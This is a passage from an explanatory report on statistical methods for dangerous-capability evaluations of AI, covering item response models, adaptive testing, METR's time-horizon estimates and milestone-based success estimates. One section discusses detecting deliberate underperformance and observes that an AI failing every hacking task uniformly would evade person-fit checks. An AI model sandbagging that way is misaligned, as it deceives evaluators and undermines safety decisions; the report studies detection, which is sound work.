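*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger dataset, with 192 AIs and 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The benchmarks measure behavior, such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully, so "ability" here means a tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards. Discrimination varied about tenfold across questions within every benchmark, and the data were inconsistent with the Rasch model's assumption that it is the same for all questions.

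But estimating discrimination takes a lot of data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the AIs into two halves, used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating questions, and checked those questions on the other half. On one benchmark, the questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. A prior that pulled extreme values toward the middle raised this to 68%. An evaluator with results from only three or eleven AIs has little choice but to use the Rasch model.

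### Short tests that adapt

Computerized adaptive testing uses the fitted difficulties to pick tasks one at a time. The program starts with a guess at the AI's ability, gives the AI the task that is most informative at that level, and updates the estimate after each result. The next task is easier after a failure and harder after a success, so the test moves toward tasks the AI has an even chance of passing. If the pool contains easy enough tasks, the AI seldom fails all the tasks it is given.

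On three of the safety benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. Either way, the test used 97–99% fewer questions than the full benchmark. The advantage of adaptive selection shrank as the number of questions increased, and with 50 questions random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried adaptive testing on software tasks, which are closer to a dangerous capability evaluation. Each agent combined a language model with a scaffold (the tools and prompts around it). They held out 30 agents whose model and scaffold each appeared separately in other agents. They used those other agents' results to predict each held-out agent's ability before it attempted any tasks, and the predictions were within 0.79 units on average. Testing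 on randomly chosen tasks with a weak prior needed about ten tasks to reach the same accuracy. By about 40 tasks the methods had converged, because the results outweighed the prior.

Many dangerous capability evaluations have fewer than forty tasks, so the starting guess about a model's ability can still affect their conclusions. The guess is least reliable for new language models, which matter most, because there are no earlier results to base it on. Adaptive testing lowers the cost of running tasks, but it needs a large pool of tasks with known difficulties, so it doesn't reduce the number that someone has to build.

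Fitted difficulties can also reveal some kinds of deliberate underperformance. A person-fit statistic detects improbable records, such as an AI failing easy questions and passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed AIs to be as cautious as possible during a test, either throughout or only in certain cases. With a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of normal AIs, the statistic caught at least 90% of the runs with selective caution but only 35% of the runs with caution throughout. Comparing the AI's estimated ability with an earlier estimate for the same AI caught 84% of the runs with caution throughout.

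An AI that deliberately fails every hacking task would be even harder to catch. Its record is perfectly consistent with very low ability, so person-fit statistics would not flag it. The evaluator would need earlier results, or easier tasks the AI is known to be able to do.

### Predicting difficulty before any run

If a program could predict a task's difficulty from its description, evaluators could place even unsolved tasks on the scale. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tested this on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including hacking and METR's autonomy tasks. They fitted a Rasch model to the results of 497 agents, then tried to predict the fitted difficulties from the task texts, using features such as how uncertain small language models were when processing a written analysis of the task.

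The predicted and fitted rankings had a correlation of 0.40 (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none) when the program was trained on other tasks from the same benchmark. For a benchmark it was not trained on, the correlation fell to 0.23. That is better than chance but far too weak to show that a new set of hacking tasks is four units harder than an older set.

Ge and colleagues report higher figures, partly because they use a different measure, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen successful run a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. On an unseen software benchmark, a predictor based on another language model's ratings of each task scored 70%. A baseline using only each AI's average success scored 57%, and a model fitted to the real results scored 91%. Krsteski and Meyer show that a poor predictor can score well on this measure. In their data, a predictor that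 gave every task the same difficulty still scored 71.5%, because differences in the agents' ability were enough to rank many of the runs.

Their study also illustrates that a task can have a high fitted difficulty because it is broken. OpenAI had audited 138 often-failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and found serious flaws in the tests or instructions of 59% of them. Agents succeeded only 9% of the time on one task with missing instructions, which was far harder for them than its description suggested. In a Rasch model, failures on such a task still lower an agent's estimated ability.

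### When one ability is not enough

A single scale implies that an AI that is better than another on easy tasks is also better on hard ones, whatever the kind of task. Real AIs are less consistent than that; in the CWE-bench results, for example, the Opus agent solved 33 tasks that the GPT-6 Astra agent never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Opus never did. Some of this is due to chance, because each agent had only four attempts per task. But Astra was also ahead on cryptography, while Opus was ahead on some other classes of security flaw.

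In the safety study, one factor explained 47% of the differences between AIs across the eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. An AI that refuses more requests scores higher on some of these benchmarks but lower on another that penalizes needless refusals, so the scores were bound to diverge somewhat. Hacking skills may be more closely correlated with one another.

A claim that an AI lacks a dangerous capability can be wrong if the AI has low overall ability but one strong skill. The AI in the earlier example, which could break only into badly configured storage servers, would get a low ability estimate. The model would then predict failure on those servers too, if other AIs find them as hard as the other tasks. If the AI failed every task it was tested on, the results wouldn't reveal the problem, because low ability would explain all of them.

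One option is to fit several abilities instead of one. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives each agent a set of capabilities and each task a set of demands. A strength can make up for a weakness in some tasks, but in others a single missing skill causes failure, as when an attack requires both finding a flaw and exploiting it. This is more realistic, but 30 tasks divided among five abilities leave only six for each. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues let every question depend on several abilities, their model had up to 25,000 parameters for 134 AIs. They preferred a simpler approach that fits each benchmark separately. For a small evaluation, that would mean reporting, say, web attacks and cryptography separately and limiting each claim to the kind of task tested.

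### Difficulties learned from weaker AIs

Evaluators estimate task difficulties from existing AIs' results, then apply those estimates to a new AI that may be stronger or work differently. A task that every earlier AI failed because it required a long chain of steps may be easy for one that can keep track of the steps. An evaluator who relied on the old estimate would then overestimate how hard the task is for the new AI.

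Published checks show that another sample of the same AIs would give similar task difficulties, but they don't show whether those difficulties hold for the next generation. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of 14,042 exam questions from the results of 1,000 AIs, and the estimates from two random halves of the AIs had a correlation of 0.99. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) used only 12 AIs and found that difficulties stayed stable when any one of them was left out. But random halves contain similar AIs, and the 1,000 AIs in the exam study cover only 50 combinations of model family and size.

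*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 problems, comes slightly closer. Its designers refitted the difficulties 47 times, each time leaving out a different AI configuration, and then scored that configuration using the refitted difficulties. Every configuration was left out once, so one refit left out the strongest but kept the second strongest. A better test would estimate the difficulties from one year's AIs and use them to predict the next year's results on each task.

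Another approach is to estimate difficulty from the tasks themselves. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that language models can now read a scoring guide and rate a task's demands cheaply, which reduces the need for a population of test-takers. Ge and colleagues' predictor worked in roughly this way, and its score of 70% on an unseen benchmark suggests that such ratings are useful but cannot replace test results. Human measures, such as the time a skilled person takes, are also independent of earlier AIs, but they may not match what AIs find hard. In the study with 32 AIs, fitted difficulty correlated at only about 0.4 to 0.6 with outside measures such as programming contests' ratings of their problems.

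### The choice of formula

Jo and Wilson (2026) make a more basic objection in *Position*, a paper first posted in 2025. They argue that the evaluator's statistical model defines what "ability" means, so a test can't measure ability independently of a model. An average score treats all tasks as equally informative. A two-parameter model gives more weight to tasks with high discrimination, so two AIs that each solve one of 30 tasks can get different ability estimates if they solve different tasks. Other models describe an AI by the separate skills it has mastered.

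Jo and Wilson applied four such theories to seven open AI models. Average score and item response ability ranked the AI models in mostly the same order, but the gaps between them differed. One AI model had the same accuracy on two sets of questions but a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that set was easier. Two skill-based statistical models gave clearly different scores for social reasoning from the same answers, because one of them could attribute some of the errors to a lack of world knowledge.

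The choice matters even more when there are only failures. The 85% figure for tasks four units easier assumes a discrimination of 1. If all the tasks have a discrimination of 2 instead, the same 30 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 99.7% on the easier ones. With a discrimination of 0.5, the limit is only 44%. The failures contain no information about which curve is right.

Jo and Wilson argue that no theory is strictly better than the others, and that reporting a plain average also means choosing a theory. They therefore don't conclude that evaluators should give up on models that separate ability from task difficulty. They want evaluators to state what a higher score means, which influences they held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another plausible theory. For a claim of absence, the evaluator could report the bound under several discrimination values, alongside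 the plain bound on the success rate for the tested tasks, which doesn't require an ability scale.

### Dividing effort between near and distant tests

Where to place new tasks depends on what the evaluator is worried about missing. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model a program that tests AIs as they become more dangerous, with tests arranged along a single scale of severity. Tests above the AI's true level detect nothing, and tests below it detect the danger at some rate per unit of the scale. The estimate is the highest level any test has detected, so it is a lower bound and tends to be too low.

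Suppose a developer sets a danger threshold at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. If tests detect danger at a rate of 0.5 per unit, the chance that no one has noticed AIs crossing the threshold by the time they reach 10 is e^(−0.5 × 5), or 8%. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built harder tests, the chance rises to about 40%. Bova and colleagues make clear that these numbers are only illustrations, and they found it difficult to estimate detection rates for real evaluations.

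Simulations by Bova and colleagues show that concentrating on one goal can backfire. Evaluators who build only tests just above the current level fall further behind if AIs improve faster than expected. Those who build tests only around a distant threshold see AIs fail repeatedly and get no warning that the AIs are approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and more severe ones.

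The information formula leads to the same advice. The table shows the approximate standard error of the ability estimate for three ways to place 30 tasks on the difficulty scale, depending on how the new AI's ability compares with what the evaluator expected.

| Placement of 30 tasks | Ability as expected | Two units higher | Four units higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the expected ability | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
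| 15 there, 15 four units harder | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| All four units harder | 1.4 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The divided set is never the most precise at either end, but it still works if the evaluator has misjudged the AI's ability. The figures of 1.4 are optimistic, because an AI that far from all the tasks will often solve all of them or none, which leaves no finite estimate of its ability.

Both arguments assume that more dangerous tasks are also harder. Bova and colleagues find only tentative support for this in how evaluators work, and the storage servers are a clear exception. So an evaluator should choose the near tasks partly for the harm they represent, even if some seem too simple to measure a leading AI.

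## METR's time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

METR's time horizon comes from an item response model that bases each task's difficulty on how long people take to do it instead of on other AIs' results, so METR can express an AI's ability in minutes and hours. Kwa and colleagues proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of their paper, when the best AI had a horizon of about an hour. Fourteen months later, METR had too few long tasks to measure the best AI well. METR publishes its data, so people inside and outside the organization have been able to check how reliable its estimates are.

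### From passes and failures to hours

Since early 2026, METR has used a set of 228 tasks in about 80 families. The set has 66 very short tasks, 157 from the HCAST collection and five from RE-Bench, a benchmark of optimization problems from AI research. The shortest task takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each AI usually makes six to eight attempts at each task.

METR then fits a curve for each AI, which relates its success rate p on a task to the human time t:

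p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is the formula from the previous section, with ln h as the AI's ability and ln t as the task's difficulty, except that the slope β belongs to the AI and not to the task. When t equals h, the AI succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which the AI succeeds at any other rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

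In a March 2026 note on modelling choices, Alexander Barry of METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an AI from February 2026, at about 12 hours. His figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and a β of about 0.6. The same curve predicts a 40% success rate on 24-hour tasks and 20% on tasks of about 120 hours, which is four times the length of the longest task in the set.

The fitting program finds the h and β that make the AI's results most probable, using the square-root family weights from the first section. METR calculates the 95% interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. The program draws about 80 families at random, with replacement, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way. It recalculates the weights, fits a new curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of these horizons form the interval. A bootstrap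 interval has no width when an AI fails every task, but this doesn't happen here because METR's tasks range from trivial to very hard, so every AI passes some and fails others.

### Why the upper limit widens first

In December 2025 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa of METR, first author of the original paper, wrote soon afterwards that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For earlier AIs, the interval had run from about half the estimate to about twice it. The table shows how both ends of the interval changed as AIs improved. The figures for the larger set, except those in the last two rows, come from METR's announcement of it. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee.

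| AI | Tasks in set | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 170 | 56 min | 28 min to 1 h 34 min | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 170 | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 170 | 2 h 53 min | 1 h 21 min to 6 h 51 min | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2.7 | 4.2 |
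| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 228 | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The upper end widens first because a strong AI fails mainly on the longest tasks, and the set has very few of them. Suppose an AI fails only two of the longest tasks, and they belong to different families. When the program draws 80 families with replacement, both families are missing from 13% of the draws. In those draws the AI seems to solve everything at that length, so the fitted curve reaches 50% at a much longer task length. The upper limit is the horizon that only 2.5% of draws exceed, so it depends on draws like these. Losing two short tasks barely changes the curve, because the set has dozens of others of similar length.

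A claim that a model lacks a capability depends on the upper end of the interval around its estimate. Suppose a developer had wanted to claim in December 2025 that Opus 4.5 could not manage a day's work. Its estimated time horizon was under five hours, but the interval extended to two and a half working days, too high to support the claim. METR later raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper end to about 12 hours. That was a big improvement from 17 extra tasks, but the interval still included horizons longer than a working day.

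Even a horizon safely below a day would mean only that the AI fails day-long tasks more than half the time. To show that it rarely succeeds, an evaluator would need to see many failures on long tasks. METR estimated that only five of the 228 tasks would take a human 16 hours or more. If an AI failed all five, and they were a random and independent sample of such tasks, the exact upper bound on its success rate would be 45%. Failing all 31 tasks of eight hours or more would lower the bound to 9.2%.

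By the time METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, its task set could no longer give a usable upper limit. METR estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the result to its website in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The interval is proportionally narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but the evidence behind it is no better, because its upper part lies beyond the longest task, where only the assumed shape of the curve determines the limit. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview can do a lot of day-long work of this kind. It can't support a claim that the model is unable to do week-long work, since no task took a week.

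### How the choice of curve moves the estimate

The bootstrap interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the set, but not for errors in how the curve is fitted. In March 2026 METR corrected such an error. Its code had included regularization, a penalty that grew with the square of β and so favored shallow curves. Most of the data on a strong AI come from tasks that it solves, and a shallow curve fitted to those tasks falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%.

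Another weakness of the standard curve is that a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When Barry changed all those failures to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula gives a strong AI almost no chance of failing a trivial task, so a few such failures make the whole fitted curve shallower and move the 50% point to longer tasks. Without them the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

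Barry tried about ten alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional careless failures and methods that assume no particular shape. For recent AIs, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. He then compared how well the methods predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI predicted them best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes.

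All of these estimates stay inside the published interval, which is reassuring for a 50% horizon. But the choice of slope matters much more at the low success rates needed to claim that a capability is absent. With its own slope, Opus 4.6 would drop to a 5% success rate on tasks of about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work. With the shared slope, it would drop to 5% at about 280 hours, or seven weeks. Neither number is trustworthy, since both are extrapolated far beyond 30 hours, and they differ by a factor of six even though the two curves nearly agree at 50%.

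The test software also affects the results somewhat. When METR moved to a new system for running its tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower on the old task set. On those tasks, o3's time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These differences are well within the confidence intervals, but they come from the set-up rather than the AIs.

### Five tasks that changed a result

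About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. An AI might have seen public tasks in training, so Barry recalculated the horizons without them. Most 50% horizons moved by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench. On a problem about training a small chat model with reinforcement learning, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. On three other RE-Bench problems, success rates rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. Outside RE-Bench, the success rate on a public symbolic regression task (finding a formula that fits some data) rose from 0% to 83%.

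Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench tasks. The model also did very well on other optimization problems. Barry therefore thinks that the scores are legitimate and that the 40% drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

For anyone relying on a failed test, the jump from 0% to 100% is the more important result. Opus 4.5's failures on the reinforcement learning problem may have been good evidence that it could not solve it. Eight straight failures, for example, would exclude a success rate above 31%. But nobody could have predicted from those failures that the next version, which METR measured two months later, would succeed every time. A developer who leaves a safety margin on the assumption that AIs improve gradually needs partial scores or easier related tasks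 to predict such a jump.

### Is a longer task a harder one?

METR's formula assumes that multiplying the human time by ten always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which could bend but never go down. All the AIs share the same spline. In the fuller of their two statistical models, each task also has a difficulty of its own:

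difficulty = f(log of human time) + family effect + task effect

Here f is the spline. The family effect lets related tasks be harder or easier together, and it replaces METR's square-root weights. The task effect allows for anything specific to a single task. The program estimates both effects from the AIs' results.

Their model also allows for correlation between an AI's repeated attempts at the same task. If these attempts were independent and had the success rates given by METR-style curves, about 60% of the groups of attempts should have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so their model gives repeated attempts less weight than it would if they were independent.

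Nguyen and Fithian tested their models by splitting the families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both models beat the shared-slope curve, the best of Barry's alternatives, on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the new curves are almost the same as the old one, so the study gives little reason to change the estimates for Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

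The spline is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AIs, however long they take people. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, but its chance of success on 15-minute tasks was not much lower than on 4-minute tasks. An evaluator might have wrongly concluded from its horizon that 15-minute tasks were well beyond its ability.

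Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, and finding out requires long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to continue the roughly straight line, and they warn that a check based on a straight-line model would miss a bend. If the spline is flat there, an AI that can do day-long tasks can already do many week-long ones, but if it is steep, week-long tasks may be further off than METR's formula implies.

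### How long the tasks really take people

All of these methods treat the human time for a task as exact, but it usually comes from a few people's attempts, and METR relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks. Estimates are much more common among long tasks, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Barry estimated the size of the errors using tasks that several people had completed and tasks that had both an early estimate and later measurements. About 80% of single human times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. So a task with an estimated length of 16 hours could actually take 4 hours or 64.

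Such errors don't average out, because the tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to have been overestimated. An AI that solves a "20-hour" task may have solved a 10-hour one. Barry tried two corrections. Capping every length at 8 hours lowered the horizons of recent AIs by 10 to 15%. The other, SIMEX, adds further random errors to the task lengths, records how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero error. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. On private tasks alone, the estimate fell to 5 hours 20 minutes, right at the lower end of the published interval. Barry puts little weight on the exact numbers and can't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%.

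A November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found errors in the other direction too. It included uncertainty about how long tasks take people, even tasks that nobody completed, when calculating the horizons. Random uncertainty widened the intervals by only 14%. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

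METR leaves failed attempts out of its estimates of how long tasks take, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task takes that person more than six hours. Kwa accepts that including these attempts would lengthen the estimates, but explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. METR combines the successful times using the geometric mean, and the ordinary average would be about 25% higher.

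So it is unclear whether the published horizons are too high or too low overall. An evaluator who wants to show that a capability is absent should pay more attention to the corrections that raise them. An increase of 28 to 47% would put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 15 to 18 hours, before allowing for the small number of tasks.

### Trends are firmer than single estimates

METR's graph of horizons against release dates is far better known than any single estimate on it. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who post it often imply that AIs may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Kwa agrees that many readers overstate what the measurements can show, but he defends the trend. He thinks the most important result was how fast the horizon doubles, not any particular AI's horizon.

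If every human time is too high by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too high by the same factor, but the doubling time does not change because each horizon is still the same multiple of the one before. The whole trend line shifts by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace of one doubling every 131 days. Errors that affect only some AIs matter more, but the horizons in the original study ranged over several orders of magnitude, so a factor-of-two error in one horizon barely changes the slope. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

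The trend still depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR enlarged its set, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. An error that grows with task length would also distort the trend. Most long tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, a point Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham. ErnestScribbler raises a similar problem: METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be checked with the public data.

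A steady doubling time also does not mean that capability grows in equal steps. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, the way degrees Celsius do for heat. For example, several doublings in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes represent little change in what an AI can do.

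A firm trend across AIs does not make up for a weak upper limit on the horizon of the particular AI a developer is deciding whether to release. The trend does help the developer judge how soon a claim will go out of date. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, the successors of an AI whose horizon is a quarter of some danger level will reach that level in under nine months.

Some readers want a time horizon at 99% reliability instead of 50%. Kwa estimates that this would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR has in its entire set. By the rule of three, showing that an AI succeeds on fewer than 1% of day-long tasks would also take about 300 such tasks, and the AI would have to fail them all. A 99% horizon would also require that almost none of the tasks be broken. If 2% were, no AI could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every AI's 99% horizon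 at zero.

### Longer tasks and tasks of judgment

In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR anticipated the shortage of long tasks, noting that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less and that it had to build much longer ones. It published results from a revised set of tasks on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluate public AIs on work that could speed up AI research. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

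The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent AIs such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR could not have measured such a horizon with the previous set, which had no tasks that long. But human completion times are also harder to establish for longer tasks. If estimates for week-long tasks are no better than the earlier ones, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take a person 10 hours or 160.

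Other new tasks require judgment, and a program can't score them. METR's staff graded evaluations that AIs had designed, and AIs were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR described newer AIs such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, even though its staff found none of the designs useful. Such grades can show improvement, but they don't translate into hours. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

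Whether the horizons carry over to ordinary work is also disputed. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its AIs do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which predicts each AI's horizon from an index of other benchmarks. The rest is consistent with Kwa's earlier point that METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while real work often is not. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

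Time horizons can also understate what an AI can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, describes agents that built a web browser or a C compiler, very well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. An evaluator therefore can't take a short horizon on messy office work as evidence that an AI can't carry out a long cyberattack. Breaking into a system can be more like building a compiler, because the AI can check whether each step has worked.

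## Experiments on tasks that no run completes

Ten failures at a task show only that the model's success rate on it is below 25.9%. Thousands more attempts would lower that figure, but one attempt at a long task can take hours. Evaluators have therefore tried to learn more from tasks that no attempt completes by starting the model partway through, measuring how much help it needs, or extrapolating from events that are more common than success. They also have to check whether the test itself caused the failures.

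### Multiplying over milestones

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe several methods, each used when the previous one gives no estimate. They first ran the whole task several times. If every run failed, they divided the task into milestones that the agent had to pass in order. They tested each milestone separately, with the environment set up as if the agent had already passed the earlier ones. They then multiplied the milestones' success rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task. An agent that passes each of three milestones 10% of the time would have an estimated success rate of 0.1%.

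Testing each milestone separately can make estimates much more precise. Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a 5% success rate, so the whole task has a success rate of 0.25%. A hundred complete runs would all fail 78% of the time, and about 95 of them would end at the first milestone and provide no data on the second. A hundred runs at each milestone would almost always include successes at both, and would cost about the same in total because each run covers only part of the task. In 2024, a group of researchers outside DeepMind simulated this case and found that the milestone estimate had 9.5 times lower variance. Each additional milestone helped less, and eight were nearly as good as sixteen.

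Milestones also give a much lower upper bound on the success rate when the agent fails at all of them. On a task called "Implement paper", which has four milestones, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues used a uniform prior for each milestone and reported a 97.5% upper limit on the success rate below 1 in 2,700. Forty failed runs of the whole task, with a uniform prior on its success rate, would have given a limit of about 1 in 12.

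The difference comes from multiplying the milestone success rates, which can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the agent finds a good plan in 5% of runs and then passes all four milestones, and passes none in the other 95%. A fresh start at any milestone succeeds 5% of the time, so the method estimates a success rate of about 1 in 160,000 for the whole task, when the true rate is 1 in 20. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-milestone example of the same problem.

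They also reanalysed the forty "Implement paper" failures to find out how many attempts someone could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the limit is 166 complete trials at 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the limit is only ten attempts at single milestones, because the agent then needs just four successes in total and loses only one attempt with each failure. Many real attacks are probably closer to the second case, since a stolen password usually still works after the next step fails. Both limits also depend on the assumption, untested here, that success rates from the prepared states are at least as high as those in real use.

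### Checking the estimates against complete runs

The researchers who ran the simulation also tested the method on ten real tasks in programming, logic and mathematics. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which completed the tasks often enough for the researchers to measure their success rates directly. They made 100 runs at each milestone and 100 complete runs.

The estimates agreed well with the measured rates when a complete run counted only if the agent submitted the right result for every milestone in the set order. The only exception was the hardest task, where the estimate was 0.1% and the measured rate was 1%. Only seven of 100 runs had passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor starting points for the next one. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose about 40-fold, to 4.3%. One success in 100 runs is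 consistent with any rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the data do not show which estimate was better.

An evaluator worried about harm cares about the outcome, however the agent reached it. When a correct final answer was enough to count as success, the measured rate was above the interval on seven of the ten tasks. Two of the seven rates were within two percentage points of the upper limit, but others were far above it. In a puzzle hunt through a series of folders, the milestone estimate was 39% and the agent succeeded 79% of the time. On a calculation about a volume of freon, the figures were 56% and 91%.

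The estimates understated the models' capabilities because agents can succeed without passing the milestones as planned. They may complete steps in a different order or skip one. In one task, an agent that had failed the earlier milestones could still guess a later answer from 12 possibilities. An agent may also find a method the designer did not expect, or complete a step without submitting the result.

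Milestones work best when a task has only one sensible route. One of DeepMind's tasks was to set up a Bitcoin wallet, which requires downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address, in that order. Milestones work less well for fixing a program with several bugs, because the agent can fix them in any order. They are usually a poor fit for breaking into a company's network too. If one route runs through a web server and another through an employee's laptop, even repeated failures at the web-server milestones don't show whether the agent could get in through the laptop.

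### Counting help and scoring a written solution

If the agent could not pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues had an expert help it. Each time the agent had to act, the model produced several possible actions, which the evaluators ranked by how probable the model considered them. The expert took the first one that seemed to make progress. Choosing the action in position i cost

log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

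The agent's first-choice action counts as 1 bit and its third choice as 3.6 bits. These bits add up over the task, and a total of b bits corresponds to a success rate of 1 in 2^b. An agent that needs its first choice twice and then its third choice uses 5.6 bits, a success rate of about 1 in 48.

But even an obvious step adds at least one bit, so ten trivial steps give a calculated success rate of at most 1 in 1,024, even for an agent that would never get them wrong. In the 2024 test, the agent succeeded in 96% of runs on a task that required it to keep doubling a number, but the rate calculated from the expert's help was 0.4%. Across the ten tasks, the calculated rates had little relation to the real ones. The bits may still be useful for comparing two models on the same task with the same expert, since a drop from 40 bits to 10 would be a warning even if neither number converts to an accurate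 success rate.

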